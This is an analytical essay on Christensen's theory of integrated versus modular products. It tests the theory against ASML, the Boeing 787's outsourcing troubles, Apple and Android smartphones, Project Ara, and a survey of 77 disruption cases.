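Throughout ASML's rise, chip-printing machines still fell short of what chipmakers needed. Adner and Kapoor report that each new generation of machines sold at a significantly higher price than the last, so chipmakers were willing to pay for finer features. Some customers were content with older machines, but ASML competed at the top of the market and often led its rivals in resolution below 100 nanometers.

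A more modular machine therefore took the lead at a time when, according to Christensen's theory, the more integrated one should have had the advantage. But Chuma and Aoshima concluded that modularity was not a major source of ASML's success. If it had been, the case would count heavily against Christensen. The timing supports their conclusion, since ASML had its modular body in 1991 and still had only 14% of the market four years later. By the time of Chuma and Aoshima's interviews, Japanese chipmakers saw no advantage in ASML's delivery times, because Nikon and Canon had made similar changes to their production.

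Several other explanations fit the timing better. New measuring methods helped Zeiss catch up with the Japanese lens makers in the mid-1990s. Japanese chipmakers were losing ground, and their long-standing secrecy about production methods had made it harder for Nikon and Canon to improve their software. ASML sold heavily to Taiwan's growing chip factories. In a statistical analysis of market shares from 1986 to 2003, Chuma found that the decline of Japanese chipmakers explains only part of Nikon's. Eighteen years of data are too few to separate the remaining causes.

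Intel, a demanding customer, behaved as Christensen would expect. It bought only Japanese machines, mainly Nikon's, because they were easier to adapt to its own processes. Nikon deliberately left room for skilled engineers to adjust the lens after assembly. Chuma and Aoshima thought machines might even become less modular as they approached the physical limits of optics.

ASML is a clearer counterexample to Christensen and Raynor's claim that an interdependent product needs a vertically integrated maker, since it relied on Zeiss for its lenses and Philips for its stages. It tied both companies closely to itself through exclusive agreements, exchanges of engineers and an interest-free loan that Zeiss repaid in lenses. Chuma thinks the difference from Nikon and Canon almost disappears if one counts the three companies as a group. On this view, engineers may still have had to design the parts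 together, but one company didn't have to make them all. The studies compare market shares, not profits, so they don't show which of the three partners gained most.

Owning a lens business did help on average. In Adner and Kapoor's fullest model, companies that made their own lenses had no advantage in a generation's fifth year, but a market share about 50% larger in its fifteenth. Adner and Kapoor suggest that technical problems with a new lens become easier to solve over time, while the risk that a supplier will exploit its position remains. Under Christensen's theory, the advantage should be largest early, when the technology is least mature.

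## The Boeing 787 and outsourcing before the interfaces were ready

ASML bought its lenses from Zeiss, but the two companies shared engineers and information for years. Boeing began designing the 787 Dreamliner airliner in January 2003 and divided the work among many more companies. It asked partners around the world to design and build whole sections, which Boeing would then join in three days.

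### A new aircraft and a new way to build it

Composites, mainly carbon fiber set in plastic resin, make up about half of the 787's primary structure, compared with 12% for Boeing's previous new aircraft, the 777. To make a section of fuselage, workers laid the material around a huge metal mold and baked it in a pressurized oven for eight to ten hours, according to AIN (2006). The resulting barrel replaced thousands of smaller parts. The 787 also uses electricity to pressurize the cabin and keep ice off the wings, which earlier airliners did with compressed air from the engines.

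Boeing promised that the 787 would burn 20% less fuel than other aircraft of its size. Airlines had ordered about 850 by January 2011, before Boeing had delivered any. They clearly wanted better performance than existing aircraft offered, so by Christensen's rule Boeing should have kept the design integrated.

Sodhi and Tang (2012), in *Application*, a chapter on supply chain risk, compare Boeing's plan with its practice on the older 737.

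| | 737 | 787 |
|---|---|---|
| Outsourced share | 35–50% | 70% |
| What suppliers did | Developed and made parts | Developed and made entire sections |
| Direct suppliers | Thousands | About 50 |
| Contracts | Fixed price, with penalties for delay | Partners shared the risk |
| Final assembly | 30 days | 3 days |

The first row exaggerates the break with the past. *A wing and a prayer* (Peterson, 2011) reports that Boeing told Reuters it bought 65% of the 787's airframe from outside, a share comparable to the 777's. The percentages measure different things, but Boeing delivered the 777 on time, so the amount of outsourcing alone cannot explain what happened to the 787.

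The bigger change was who designed the parts. On earlier aircraft, Boeing had usually designed them and given suppliers detailed blueprints. In *Advanced Skills Required for Engineering Leaders in Global Product Development*, Ayubi (2011) writes that on the 787, Boeing set the preliminary design and the main interface requirements, and partners "were supposed to figure out all the details". Ayubi was an engineering manager on the 787's wing, which Boeing was outsourcing for the first time. Partners with adjoining parts had to settle the details of their interfaces with each other, and Boeing acted as referee.

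### Hart-Smith's warning

L. J. Hart-Smith, a senior engineer in Boeing's research unit, had argued against this kind of plan in a paper at a company symposium in February 2001. The engineers and managers who heard him liked the paper, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* (2003).

Hart-Smith's best-known argument, in *Out-Sourced Profits* (2001), was that a company that gives away work also gives away the profit on it. On the Douglas DC-10 airliner, the suppliers made all the profits while Douglas absorbed the cost overruns. He blamed excessive outsourcing partly on managers' use of return on net assets, the ratio of profit to the value of a company's factories and other assets. Selling a factory can raise this ratio even if doing so makes the product more expensive.

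His engineering argument matched the 787's later problems more closely. An outside supplier needs a more complete specification than a colleague does, and small errors in separate sections can add up until the sections no longer fit. Workers can slightly adjust the end of a fuselage barrel only if its maker has left some of the skin and stiffeners near that end unfastened. A supplier that finishes more of the barrel can therefore make final assembly harder.

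Hart-Smith concluded that a company has to redesign the joints whenever it changes who does which work. Boeing had done this on the 737. When its plant in Wichita, Kansas, began completing whole fuselages, engineers replaced the joints between barrels with adjustable upper and lower panels. Hart-Smith did not object to buying engines or electronics, since a few specialists could supply many aircraft makers efficiently.

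### Missing parts and hidden suppliers

The first 787's sections reached Boeing's factory in Everett, Washington, in May 2007. *Risk Sharing in Joint Product Development* (Zhao, 2016) reports that the structure of the rear fuselage, made by the American company Vought, was only 16% complete and that none of its systems were in place. Boeing's mechanics had to finish the suppliers' work, often with incomplete or missing production records.

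Fasteners were also scarce. Alcoa, a major supplier, quoted a 60-week wait, so mechanics installed temporary fasteners in the first few aircraft. Poor documentation made these hard to replace.

The Seattle Times' *Boeing finds 787 pieces aren't quite a perfect fit* (2007) describes a 0.3-inch gap between the 787's nose, made by Spirit AeroSystems, and the section behind it, made by Kawasaki. Engineers in several countries had worked on a shared digital model that was supposed to prevent such mismatches. The sections had sagged during transport because their frames and floor beams were incomplete. Boeing soon closed the gap, and Hans Weber, an outside consultant, thought such a gap was not unusual. But he warned that misaligned sections would be harder to correct once they arrived with wiring and insulation installed, much as Hart-Smith had argued.

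Boeing also didn't know who was doing some of the work. Vought realized that it couldn't integrate its systems and hired another company to coordinate its suppliers, without telling Boeing. A shared computer system was supposed to alert Boeing to problems further down the supply chain, but some suppliers entered information late or inaccurately.

### Dates and costs

Boeing had planned the first flight for August 2007. The aircraft flew on December 15, 2009, and Boeing completed the first delivery, to the Japanese airline ANA, on September 25, 2011. Zhao compares the program with two other large airliners:

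| Aircraft | Start of program | Planned first delivery | Actual first delivery | Delay | Development cost to all companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 777 | January 1990 | May 1995 | May 1995 | None | $6–7 billion |
| Airbus A380 | December 2000 | February 2006 | October 2007 | 20 months | About $13 billion |
| Boeing 787 | January 2003 | May 2008 | September 2011 | 40 months | At least $20 billion |

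Boeing had hoped to develop the 787 for $6 billion. Zhao puts the overrun by the first delivery at at least $11 billion, made up of about $5 billion in penalties to customers, $3.5 billion in extra research and development, and $2.5 billion in write-offs for defects. The public radio station KNKX (2011) cites estimates of $12 billion to $18 billion without a breakdown. *After 3 years, Boeing Dreamliner becomes reality* (International Business Times, 2011) cites a Seattle Times estimate of more than $32 billion, but that is for the program's total cost and is not comparable with the overruns.

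### The joint between wing and body

Boeing found the most serious structural weakness in May 2009, at the joint between the wings and the fuselage. Mitsubishi made the wings, and Fuji made the center wing box, the structure inside the fuselage that connects them. Composite rods called stringers stiffen the skin on both sides of the joint. At the joint, each wing stringer widens into a cap that helps carry the load into the fuselage.

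Engineers tested the joint by bending the wings of a full-size airframe upward. Layers of composite at the stringer caps began to separate from the wing skin just above the greatest load expected in service, according to a 2026 article in Aerospace Testing International. The test also damaged Fuji's side of the joint. Boeing's computer models had predicted neither problem. Engineers cut U-shaped notches into the stringer ends to redirect the load and added fittings at 34 places. The joint passed a new test on November 30, about two weeks before the first flight.

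Christensen and Raynor's three conditions for a workable interface help explain what went wrong. One of them, specifiability, requires knowing which details of a part matter to the part next to it. Boeing could specify the joint's dimensions and the loads it had to carry, but the shape of the stringer ends turned out to matter too, and the original design had it wrong.

Verifiability held only in part. Inspectors could measure each company's structure, but strain gauges revealed the weakness only after workers had joined the structures, because testing a wing alone would not show how its load passed into Fuji's box.

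Predictability failed most clearly, because nobody had correctly worked out how force would pass between Mitsubishi's and Fuji's parts. Both companies could have built exactly what the drawings showed and still produced a weak joint.

Boeing blamed manufacturing, while insiders blamed the design. A design flaw is more convincing, because the models were wrong and the repair changed the stringer ends throughout the joint. If the only problem had been parts that did not match their drawings, better inspection might have been enough.

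Keeping the work inside Boeing might not have prevented the flaw. According to *Boeing Fixes 787 Flaws, Vows Test Flight by Yearend*, Boeing had designed this area together with Mitsubishi and Fuji. An in-house team relying on the same models could easily have made the same mistake. Dividing the work probably did more harm during the repair, which involved parts from two companies, than during the design.

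### Other explanations for the delay

New materials explain part of the delay. Boeing had used composites before, but never so extensively. The aviation analyst Richard Aboulafia told MIT Technology Review that Boeing's outsourcing might have worked with a traditional design but was bound to fail with composites and new production techniques. But by Zhao's count, unexpected technical problems probably caused only three of the seven major delays. The first four delays postponed the first flight by a total of 22 months, and Zhao traces them to parts shortages, unfinished work and wrongly installed fasteners. Strikes account for only three of the 40 months of delay.

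It is less clear that the schedule was too short. Sodhi and Tang say Boeing wanted to cut development from the usual six years to four. Zhao counts from January 2003, which gives Boeing 64 months, the same time the 777 took. ANA placed the launch order in April 2004, about four years before the planned delivery, so the two accounts may start at different points. Even an ordinary schedule would have been tight for introducing a new material, new design software and a new way of working with suppliers all at once.

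Boeing also chose some partners badly. Vought had no engineering department when Boeing selected it to design the rear fuselage. Global Aeronautica, a joint venture that assembled the center fuselage, hired workers with no aerospace experience and trained them in federal aviation rules only after the work was late.

The contracts may have made matters worse. Partners paid for their own development work and received no money until Boeing had a certified aircraft to deliver. Boeing expected this to motivate them to finish on time, but Zhao argues that it encouraged delay, because a company could save money by working slowly while the others shared the cost of finishing late.

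An invented example shows how this could happen. Four companies work one after another, and each month of delay costs the program $8 million, which they share equally. A company that takes an extra month saves $3 million by using fewer or cheaper workers and pays $2 million for the delay, so it gains $1 million. If all four do this, the program is four months late. Each company then pays $8 million and saves $3 million, so it is $5 million worse off than if everyone had been on time.

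Companies working in parallel have a different reason to slow down. Boeing cannot finish the aircraft until the last section arrives, so a partner that expects another to be late gains nothing by hurrying.

Zhao goes further and suggests that most of the delays may have been deliberate. The evidence is weak, because Zhao infers the companies' motives from their mistakes. Vought might have been late because it wanted to save money or because it did not know how to do the work. Partners also had a strong reason to finish, since they were spending their own money while they waited for payment.

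Klein (2013), in *Does Boeing Have an Outsourcing Problem?*, objects to blaming outsourcing at all. He cites the economist Thomas Hubbard, who points out that companies also struggle to get good work from their own divisions. The 787's fourth delay supports their argument, since Boeing's own workers installed fasteners incorrectly in its factory because its engineers had written confusing instructions.

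### Taking work back

Boeing took back control partly by buying its partners' factories. In 2009 it paid $580 million for Vought's operations in South Carolina, and it later bought the Italian company Alenia's half of Global Aeronautica. It also sent its own staff to suppliers around the world and paid Spirit about $125 million in 2008 to keep that company working.

Boeing set up a Production Integration Center in Everett, where staff tracked the progress of major sections at seven main partners around the clock and could bring all seven into a video meeting to solve a problem. A Boeing manager doubted that opening it earlier would have prevented the delay, according to The Daily Herald's *Boeing's integration center helps keep the Dreamliner on track* (2009). Kotha and Srikanth give more weight to such measures in *Managing a Global Partnership Model* (2013). They found that Boeing used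 the center, shared workplaces and its bargaining power to see what its partners were doing and who knew what.

Problems with the joints continued. CALCE's *Lessons from Boeing's 787 Dreamliner and 737 MAX* (2026) summarizes a University of Maryland study, led by Michael Pecht, that lists gaps in the fuselage and faulty shims, the thin pieces that fill such gaps. The study recommends that Boeing keep critical components in-house or control their suppliers much more tightly.

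Boeing's largest reversal came on December 8, 2025, when it completed its purchase of Spirit AeroSystems, the Wichita operation it had sold in 2005. Knobbe Martens' *Boeing Completes Acquisition of Spirit AeroSystems with IP Divestiture* gives the price as $4.7 billion, or $8.3 billion including debt. About 15,000 workers joined Boeing, and Airbus took over the operations that supplied Airbus aircraft.

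Boeing's purchase of Spirit included major structures for the 787, but it is weak evidence that an unsettled design needs a single owner. Spirit also made fuselages for the 737, which first flew in 1967, and Boeing said it wanted better quality and a more stable supply chain. Both are reasons to own a supplier even when engineers understand the interfaces well.

### Early interfaces and bad management

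In *The 787's Problems Run Deeper Than Outsourcing* (2013), James Allworth, who had written a book with Christensen, applies Christensen's theory to the case. He argues that Boeing was wrong to divide the design before its engineers understood how the pieces would work together. Each surprise then meant renegotiating with suppliers, and changing one company's part could force changes to another's. He contrasts Boeing with Apple, which outsources manufacturing but keeps control of the design.

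The problems with the joints support this argument, but bad management explains more of the delay whose cause is known. The wing joint problem held up the first flight by about five and a half months, from the end of June to mid-December 2009. The four earlier delays, which added 22 months, mostly involved failures that a careful company could have avoided even with the design work divided. Unsettled interfaces may also have caused some of the unfinished work, since Zhao notes that engineers had to redesign joints between sections but does not say how much time this took.

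The 787 was never very modular in Ulrich's sense. No airline could buy a rear fuselage from another company, and a change to one section could affect its neighbors. Even the engines were hard to exchange. Boeing wanted airlines to switch between Rolls-Royce and General Electric engines in 24 hours, but Sodhi and Tang report that it took 15 days. Boeing had divided an integrated product among separate companies as if it were modular. This supports Christensen and Raynor's warning about interfaces more than their claim that one company must make every critical part, since ASML and Zeiss managed to divide the work on an integrated product by cooperating closely.

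Some suppliers also suffered heavy losses, so profits did not simply move to them as Hart-Smith had predicted. Airlines canceled some 787 orders but kept most, and the market did not shift to a more integrated aircraft. Boeing's *15 years on, the 787 Dreamliner continues to lead* (August 2026) described an expansion to build more 787s. The closest Airbus competitor, the A350, arrived later and also relied on outside companies for about half of its airframe. The 787 is therefore better evidence about the cost of developing a product this way than about which design customers prefer.

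## Smartphones and Apple's lasting integration

Phone buyers have had something close to a choice between integrated and modular designs since 2008, which airlines did not have with the 787. That year, the first phone with Google's Android operating system went on sale, a year after Apple's iPhone. Apple designs the iPhone's hardware and software together, while Google offers Android to other manufacturers, which combine it with processors, screens and cameras from many suppliers. Christensen made forecasts about phones before and during this competition.

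### Forecasts from 2004 to 2012

In the March 2004 talk on Asymco, Christensen described work he had done on cellphones with a student. At the time, Nokia and Motorola designed their own processors and operating systems. He said phones had gained so many features that the limits now lay elsewhere in the system. He therefore expected handsets to become modular and profits to move to the "back end". Motorola could sell its chips, and Nokia its operating system, to a thousand Chinese assemblers competing on price.

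Nokia then announced that it would offer its operating system for almost nothing. Christensen at first thought this was idiotic, but his student thought it was clever, because a free operating system left Microsoft with nothing to charge for and let Nokia keep its hardware proprietary. Google later did something similar with Android, but to protect its advertising business.

But in the same talk, Christensen said that wireless internet access was not yet good enough and needed a proprietary system, like those making a lot of money for DoCoMo and J-Phone in Japan. He thought the same of handheld devices like the BlackBerry. A smartphone is both a phone and a handheld internet device, so the 2004 talk could support either outcome. Christensen also tentatively suggested that Linux would spread on wireless handhelds and draw applications away from Windows desktops. That was a good guess, since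 Android is based on Linux.

His later forecasts were about Apple. Thompson's 2013 critique, Stratechery's *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong*, collects three of them:

- **January 2006.** Christensen doubted that Apple could keep up the iPod's success, because music players would become modular as they matured.
- **June 2007.** He said his theory predicted that Apple would not succeed with the iPhone, because it was a better phone of a kind that Nokia and others had every reason to fight for.
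- **May 2012.** He pointed out that Android was growing much faster than the iPhone and said, "I worry that modularity will do its work on Apple."

Christensen later admitted that his 2007 forecast was wrong, and said the iPhone had disrupted computers more than phones. That forecast is a poor test of his views on integration because it depended on how hard established companies would fight. The iPod did fade, but the iPhone, which was at least as integrated, replaced it. His 2012 forecast does test his claim about modular designs, though he didn't say when it would come true.

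### Units, revenue and profit

Phone makers shipped 254.7 million smartphones in the third quarter of 2026, 20% fewer than a year earlier, according to Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3*. The next table combines shipment shares from the research firm Omdia, reported in DoNews' *Omdia：2026年第三季度全球智能手机市场下滑20%*, with revenue figures from its competitor Counterpoint, reported in 황 (2026), *애플, 3분기 글로벌 스마트폰 매출 점유율 50%⋯역대 최고*. Apple's average price comes from Caruana (2026), *Apple takes half of global smartphone revenue as iPhone prices climb*.

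| Maker | Share of phones shipped | Share of revenue | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 22% | 50% | Over $1,000 |
| Samsung | 23% | 19% | $367 |
| All others | 55% | 31% | About $250 |

The last price is calculated from the shares and the overall average price of $442. Nearly all the phones in the bottom two rows run Android, apart from some of Huawei's, so Android phones outsell iPhones by more than three to one.

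Apple's share of smartphone profit has usually been larger than its share of revenue, but estimates vary. The research firm Strategy Analytics put its profit share at 88.7% in the last quarter of 2014, according to Fortune (2015), and at 91% in the third quarter of 2016, according to *Apple’s iPhone Has Set a New Profit Record* (Reisinger, 2016). Counterpoint's estimate for the second quarter of 2018 was 62%, on 12% of phones sold, according to *With 12% market share, Apple took 62% of global cellphone profits* (Peters, 2018). Its estimate for 2022 was 85%, according to *Apple Captured 85% of Global Smartphone Profits Last Year* (iClarified, 2023). Apple's share also varies greatly by season, because it launches most of its phones in the fall. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2020, its share of profit rose from 51% to 86%, according to Apple World Today.

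Modular phones have outsold integrated ones, as Christensen expected, but the integrated design has earned more profit. His law of conservation of attractive profits explains the Android side of the market fairly well. Many companies assemble similar phones from similar parts, and most of them earn little. Google, at the "back end", earns advertising revenue when people search on these phones. It also paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, so some of the back-end profit goes to the integrated phone maker.

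The contrast between Apple and other phone makers grew sharper in 2026, when memory prices rose steeply. In the second quarter, every major phone maker except Apple had a lower gross margin than a year before (Ma, 2026, *Global Smartphone Gross Profit Tracker by Brand, Q2 2026*). In the third quarter, Samsung's phone and network business lost 0.6 trillion won while its chip division earned 106.5 trillion (박, 2026, *삼성전자 DX, 두 분기 연속 적자…스마트폰 6천억원·가전 2천억원 손실*), though only part of the chip profit came from phones. A memory shortage explains this better than Christensen's shift of profit from the assembler to the component maker. Memory is a standard part, and phone makers can switch suppliers, so his theory gives no particular reason for it to be so profitable.

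### What Apple designs and what it buys

Apple has designed more of the iPhone itself over time. The iPhone 4 of 2010 was the first iPhone with an Apple-branded processor, and in 2012 Apple began designing the processor's cores instead of using Arm's. It added its own graphics processor in 2017.

The modem, which connects a phone to the cellular network, took longer. It has to work with many generations of equipment on networks around the world. Apple bought most of Intel's smartphone modem business in 2019, but its first modem, the C1, did not reach customers until the iPhone 16e in February 2025. The iPhone Air got a faster version that September, while the other new models still used Qualcomm modems. All the new models, including the Air, had a new Apple chip for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth.

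Apple was still bringing components in-house 18 years after the first iPhone, as Seagate and Western Digital had done with disk drives. This is contrary to Christensen's theory. Apple said its modem used less power, which is a reason to design the parts together. But it had also fought Qualcomm in court for two years over license fees, so it may have made the modem simply to stop paying a supplier it disliked.

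Apple still buys many components and services from other companies. TSMC makes its processors, and contractors such as Foxconn assemble the phones. Screens come from Samsung and LG, camera sensors from Sony, and memory from several suppliers. Apple also turned to Google's Gemini for AI, a partnership Counterpoint Research mentions in its review of Apple's results for late 2025.

Samsung is more vertically integrated than Apple because it owns more of its value chain. It makes memory, screens, camera sensors and some of its own processors. But its phones depend on Google's operating system, so the iPhone is the more integrated product. Apple has still earned more from phones, which suggests that owning factories is not the source of high profits.

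Apple also controls how apps reach the iPhone. For years its App Store was the only ordinary way to install them, and Apple takes a commission of up to 30% on digital sales. The European Union forced Apple to allow other app stores in 2024, and a similar Japanese law took full effect in December 2025.

### Can a phone be too pleasant to use?

Thompson explains Apple's success by arguing that Christensen studied the wrong buyers. Businesses bought disk drives and most early PCs, and their purchasing managers compared features and prices but would never use most of the machines themselves. Thompson cites an estimate that companies bought about 75% of PCs in the 1990s. Consumers use what they buy, and once a product does its job, they value ease of use most. He thinks ease of use is "impossible to overshoot", since nobody has ever switched to a worse product because the better one was too enjoyable.

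He compared the iPhones of 2013 with their rivals, which had higher-resolution screens, more camera pixels and faster clock speeds. He argued that the iPhone was better in how its touchscreen felt and how long its battery lasted for the phone's size. He also cited game consoles, since every successful console had been closed and integrated.

Every's *Disrupting Disruption Pt. 2* objects that nobody values anything infinitely. Few people would pay $10,000 for a phone with ten times the speed, storage and camera resolution. If Thompson means only that some customers will always pay a reasonable premium for the best experience, he is close to saying that people buy what they think suits them best. Every argues instead that even the best phones still fall short, so integrated designs are winning as the theory predicts. But its list of what people want includes a battery that lasts forever and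 storage that never runs out. No phone will ever meet that standard, so Every's defense is as hard to disprove as Thompson's argument.

Thompson's own account of the Macintosh also counts against his argument. He writes that the Mac kept selling because it was easier to use, and that its sales collapsed only once Windows 95 was "good enough". If so, a modular product can come close enough on ease of use to take an integrated product's customers. He could reply that most of those customers were businesses. Data on sales to home users alone would help settle whether that reply holds.

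An integrated design may be necessary for Apple's kind of product, but it clearly isn't enough to earn Apple's profits. BlackBerry designed its own phones and operating system, and so did Microsoft after it bought Nokia's phone business in 2014. Both had far fewer apps than Apple or Google, and both left the market within a few years. Google now designs the Pixel phone, its operating system and its processor. Pixel shipments grew 25% in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research, but Google remained outside the top five phone makers.

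### New uses and old phones

A second defense of Christensen is that phones keep becoming good enough and then falling short again, because people find new uses for them. Video, games and navigation all needed faster chips and better batteries than calls and email did. Apple's 86% share of profit in late 2020 came with its first 5G phones, as this explanation predicts. However, Apple closed that performance gap with Qualcomm 5G modems, which its competitors could also buy.

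More recent evidence is mixed. People kept their phones for almost four years on average in 2025, and My Mobile India's *iPhones Now Account For One in Four Active Smartphones Globally* attributes this partly to small yearly improvements in hardware. That suggests phones have overshot what people need, at least enough for them to skip the next model. AI might make people want more than their phones can do, but in October 2026 Omdia did not yet consider it a main reason to buy a phone. Apple launched its first folding phone, the iPhone Duo, that fall.

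Yet buyers have been spending more on each phone. Sales of phones priced at $1,000 or more nearly doubled in a year, to $38.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026). Rising memory costs account for some of this. A person who keeps a phone for four years may also be willing to pay more for it. Long replacement cycles therefore show that owners don't much value one year's progress, but one can't infer much from them about which phone owners will choose next.

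### Loyal owners

Brand and switching costs could explain Apple's profits even if the iPhone performed no better than its rivals. An iPhone owner who switches to Android has to buy some apps again, learn a new system and give up an Apple Watch. Counterpoint's Tarun Pathak said Apple was able to pass higher memory costs on to customers in 2026 with little loss of demand, as 황 reports. Either customers who cannot easily leave or a much better product would give a company this pricing power.

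Christensen could not easily accept the brand explanation, because he had argued in 2004 that a brand is valuable while customers are dissatisfied with even the best product they can find, and loses its value once products are more than adequate. If Apple's brand still commands a high price among people who have all the performance they can use, he was wrong about brands as well as phones.

The new app store rules in Europe and Japan make it possible to test part of this. If control of apps keeps customers from leaving, a larger share of iPhone owners should switch to Android there than in countries without such rules. But apps are only one reason customers stay, and the rules don't reduce the effort of learning a new system.

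### The most demanding customers

Apple's position seems at first to fit Christensen's expectation that integrated companies would keep the most demanding customers. Apple sold 65% of phones costing $600 or more in the first half of 2026, and Samsung sold 19%, according to Counterpoint figures reported in 9to5Mac's *Apple holds 65% of the premium smartphone market*.

But this tier was growing, and reached a record 29% of smartphone sales, up four percentage points in a year. When cheap phones improve faster than people's needs, more customers should be content with them, and the top tier should shrink. The growth is weaker evidence against that prediction than it looks, because higher component costs can push a phone over a fixed $600 line and makers have cut back on cheap models. Apple's share within the tier has meanwhile slipped from 74% in the first half of 2022, a small move in the direction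 Christensen expected. Most of the loss went to makers other than Apple and Samsung, whose combined share rose from 9% to 16%.

It is also doubtful that the people in this tier are the demanding ones. Someone may pay $1,000 for a phone because friends have the same one, then use it mostly for messages. Sorting customers by the price they paid assumes what it is meant to show, that cheaper phones could not satisfy any iPhone buyer. Apple also accounts for a quarter of all phones in use, which is far from the "minor player" that Christensen said it had become in computers.

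### Project Ara

Android phones are modular for their makers, who can choose among suppliers, but owners cannot replace the processor or camera with a better one. Google tried to change that with Project Ara, which began at Motorola when Google owned it and became public in October 2013. Google planned a phone whose owner would slide modules for the processor, battery, camera and other parts into slots in a metal frame. Magnets would hold the modules in place, and a shared network in the frame would carry data and power. Google hoped to make a basic version from about $50 worth of parts.

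Each module needed its own case and connector, plus extra electronics to communicate with the rest. Paul Eremenko, who led the project, estimated in 2014 that this would add roughly 25% to a phone's size, weight and power use. All three are global characteristics in Ulrich's sense. A phone that normally runs for 16 hours would last 12.8 if it used 25% more power, unless the maker fitted a larger battery and made it thicker still. The extra parts also cost money, a serious problem for a phone meant to be cheap.

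A penalty of this size matters much more for batteries than for chips. At the fast growth rates Christensen gave for transistors, a product that is 20% worse meets a given customer's needs less than a year later than it otherwise would. If battery life improves 5% a year, the delay is nearly five years when people's needs stay the same and nearly twelve when their needs grow 3% a year. These battery rates are invented, but they illustrate how customers can have far more processing power than they use and still reject a modular phone.

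In May 2016 Google announced a new design in which the frame now permanently contained the processor, screen, battery and antennas, and the remaining slots were for extras such as cameras and speakers. Rafa Camargo, who ran the engineering, said user studies had found that most people did not care about swapping a phone's core parts and just wanted them to work. Google canceled the project that September, before it had sold any phones.

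Ara never went on sale, so its failure does not prove that customers would have rejected it. Google was also trying to simplify its hardware business at the time. Still, the redesign is informative because Google's engineers made it while they were committed to modularity. They kept the interfaces around parts that people might want to choose and removed the ones that used the most space and power. By Baldwin and Clark's reasoning, the option to replace a part has little value if hardly anyone wants to use it.

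### Measuring "good enough"

Almost any result can be made to fit Christensen's 2012 forecast. If the test is Android's share of shipments, he was right. If iPhone buyers don't switch, a defender can say that their phones are not good enough yet, that a new use has raised the standard, or that these buyers belong to the top tier. Each explanation may be true, but if defenders can use any of the three after the event, the theory predicts nothing about Apple.

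Researchers could fix this by measuring how much customers will pay for better performance when everything else about the phone stays the same. They could start with the price gap between a new iPhone and last year's model on the second-hand market, because both have the same brand, apps and operating system. Wear and warranties also affect that gap, so a better method would be an experiment in which people choose between new phones that differ only in battery life, speed, camera quality and price. The researchers would state in advance what counts as overshoot, for example when most people in a group would not pay $50 for the improvement expected over the next two years.

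Christensen's theory would then predict that this group moves to cheaper modular phones within a stated time. If its members kept buying iPhones, researchers could look for the reason in a second experiment with people choosing their first smartphone, who have no apps to lose. These people would use both kinds of phone for a few weeks with the logos covered, which would remove some of the effect of the brand. If they still paid extra for the iPhone, that would support Thompson's explanation. If only existing owners paid extra, switching costs would be the more likely reason.

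## Tests across many industries

Disk drives, the IBM PC and the iPhone are famous cases because something dramatic happened to the companies involved. Such cases can show how a theory works, but not how often it holds. Danneels (2004), in *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered*, criticizes Christensen's evidence for his wider theory of how newcomers overtake established firms on these grounds, because every new technology in Christensen's case studies eventually succeeded. The case studies leave out failures that may have looked just as promising at the start, such as the Iridium satellite phone system. Luck could also explain some of the successes, because if enough companies bet on different technologies, a few will win, and historians can find reasons afterward.

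Danneels adds that Christensen gave no clear criteria for recognizing a disruptive technology. Plotting one or two measures against customers' needs works for disk drives, which customers chose mainly by size and capacity. But car buyers trade off speed, range, styling, safety, noise, fuel efficiency and much else, so an analyst who already knows the outcome can choose a measure that fits it.

Danneels's remedy is to predict outcomes in advance. Christensen did so several times, and Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh describe two of his failed predictions in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). In 1995 Christensen and Joseph Bower suggested that makers of 1.8-inch disk drives would displace companies that kept to the 2.5-inch size. When an executive at Conner disagreed, they replied that he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against".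 The 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch sizes came to dominate, and manufacturers stopped making 1.8-inch drives. In 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would displace X-ray imaging, but better X-ray methods and MRI confined it to specialized uses such as prenatal care. Christensen's colleagues later counted four correct forecasts out of six. Each side chose which forecasts to count, so neither list gives a fair success rate.

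### Seventy-seven of Christensen's own examples

Christensen argued that statistical tests used measures too crude for his theory, and that only detailed case histories could test it. King and Baatartogtokh therefore took all 77 examples of disruption from *The Innovator's Dilemma* and *The Innovator's Solution* and consulted at least one expert on each. They surveyed 79 people, though King (2017) puts the number at 82 in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*. He reports that 58% were academics, 18% had written book-length histories outside academia, 10% were financial analysts and 14% had taken part in the industry. The experts answered anonymously, and the interviewers did not mention disruption until the end.

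| Element of the theory | Cases that fit |
|---|---|
| Established companies were improving their products | 53 (69%) |
| They improved faster than most customers could absorb (overshoot) | 17 (22%) |
| They were able to respond to the newcomer's innovation | 47 (61%) |
| They floundered because of it, meaning they lost substantial market share | 48 (62%) |
| All four | 7 (9%) |

The method favored Christensen because he had picked the examples himself and because King and Baatartogtokh counted the answer that supported him when experts on the same case disagreed. The seven cases that fit include Salesforce, Amazon and the accounting program QuickBooks. Even these are open to argument. Danneels had cited Amazon as an exception to the usual pattern because it started in the mainstream market.

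Christensen's prediction about modular designs depends on overshoot, the element that fit least often. One doctor, asked whether surgery had overshot patients' needs before less invasive methods arrived, replied, "What would such overshoot look like: too little risk of death?" Data rates on office networks rose quickly, but customers kept finding uses for the extra speed.

Established companies lost ground to newcomers in 48 cases, and in at least 31 of those the experts saw no overshoot. King and Baatartogtokh offer other explanations. In at least 40% of the cases, changing conditions gave large companies a greater advantage, so fewer could survive. In at least 30%, so many newcomers entered the market that some were likely to find the best business model before the few established companies did. Other established companies, such as American steelmakers, were already struggling with pension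 and health care costs.

The survey's wording may have lowered the count for overshoot. The question was about "most customers", but Christensen's theory requires overshoot in only one tier of the market. The answer could be "no" even if a product exceeded the needs of its least demanding buyers. Some newcomers also sold to people who had lacked the money or skill to use the older product, and those people were not getting more performance than they needed.

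King and Baatartogtokh did not ask whether the products were integrated or modular, a question that would hardly make sense for some of their examples, such as community colleges and department stores. Their result therefore leaves open whether modular designs win after overshoot, but it suggests that overshoot is less common than Christensen thought. The computing cases are more damaging to his theory. King and Baatartogtokh expected to find overshoot in computing, but their experts thought it was infrequent, because companies used faster chips to serve less skilled customers. The first Macintosh, for example, used its processor to run a graphical interface. If the experts are right, much of the computer industry became modular without the overshoot that Christensen considered necessary.

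### Replies to the survey

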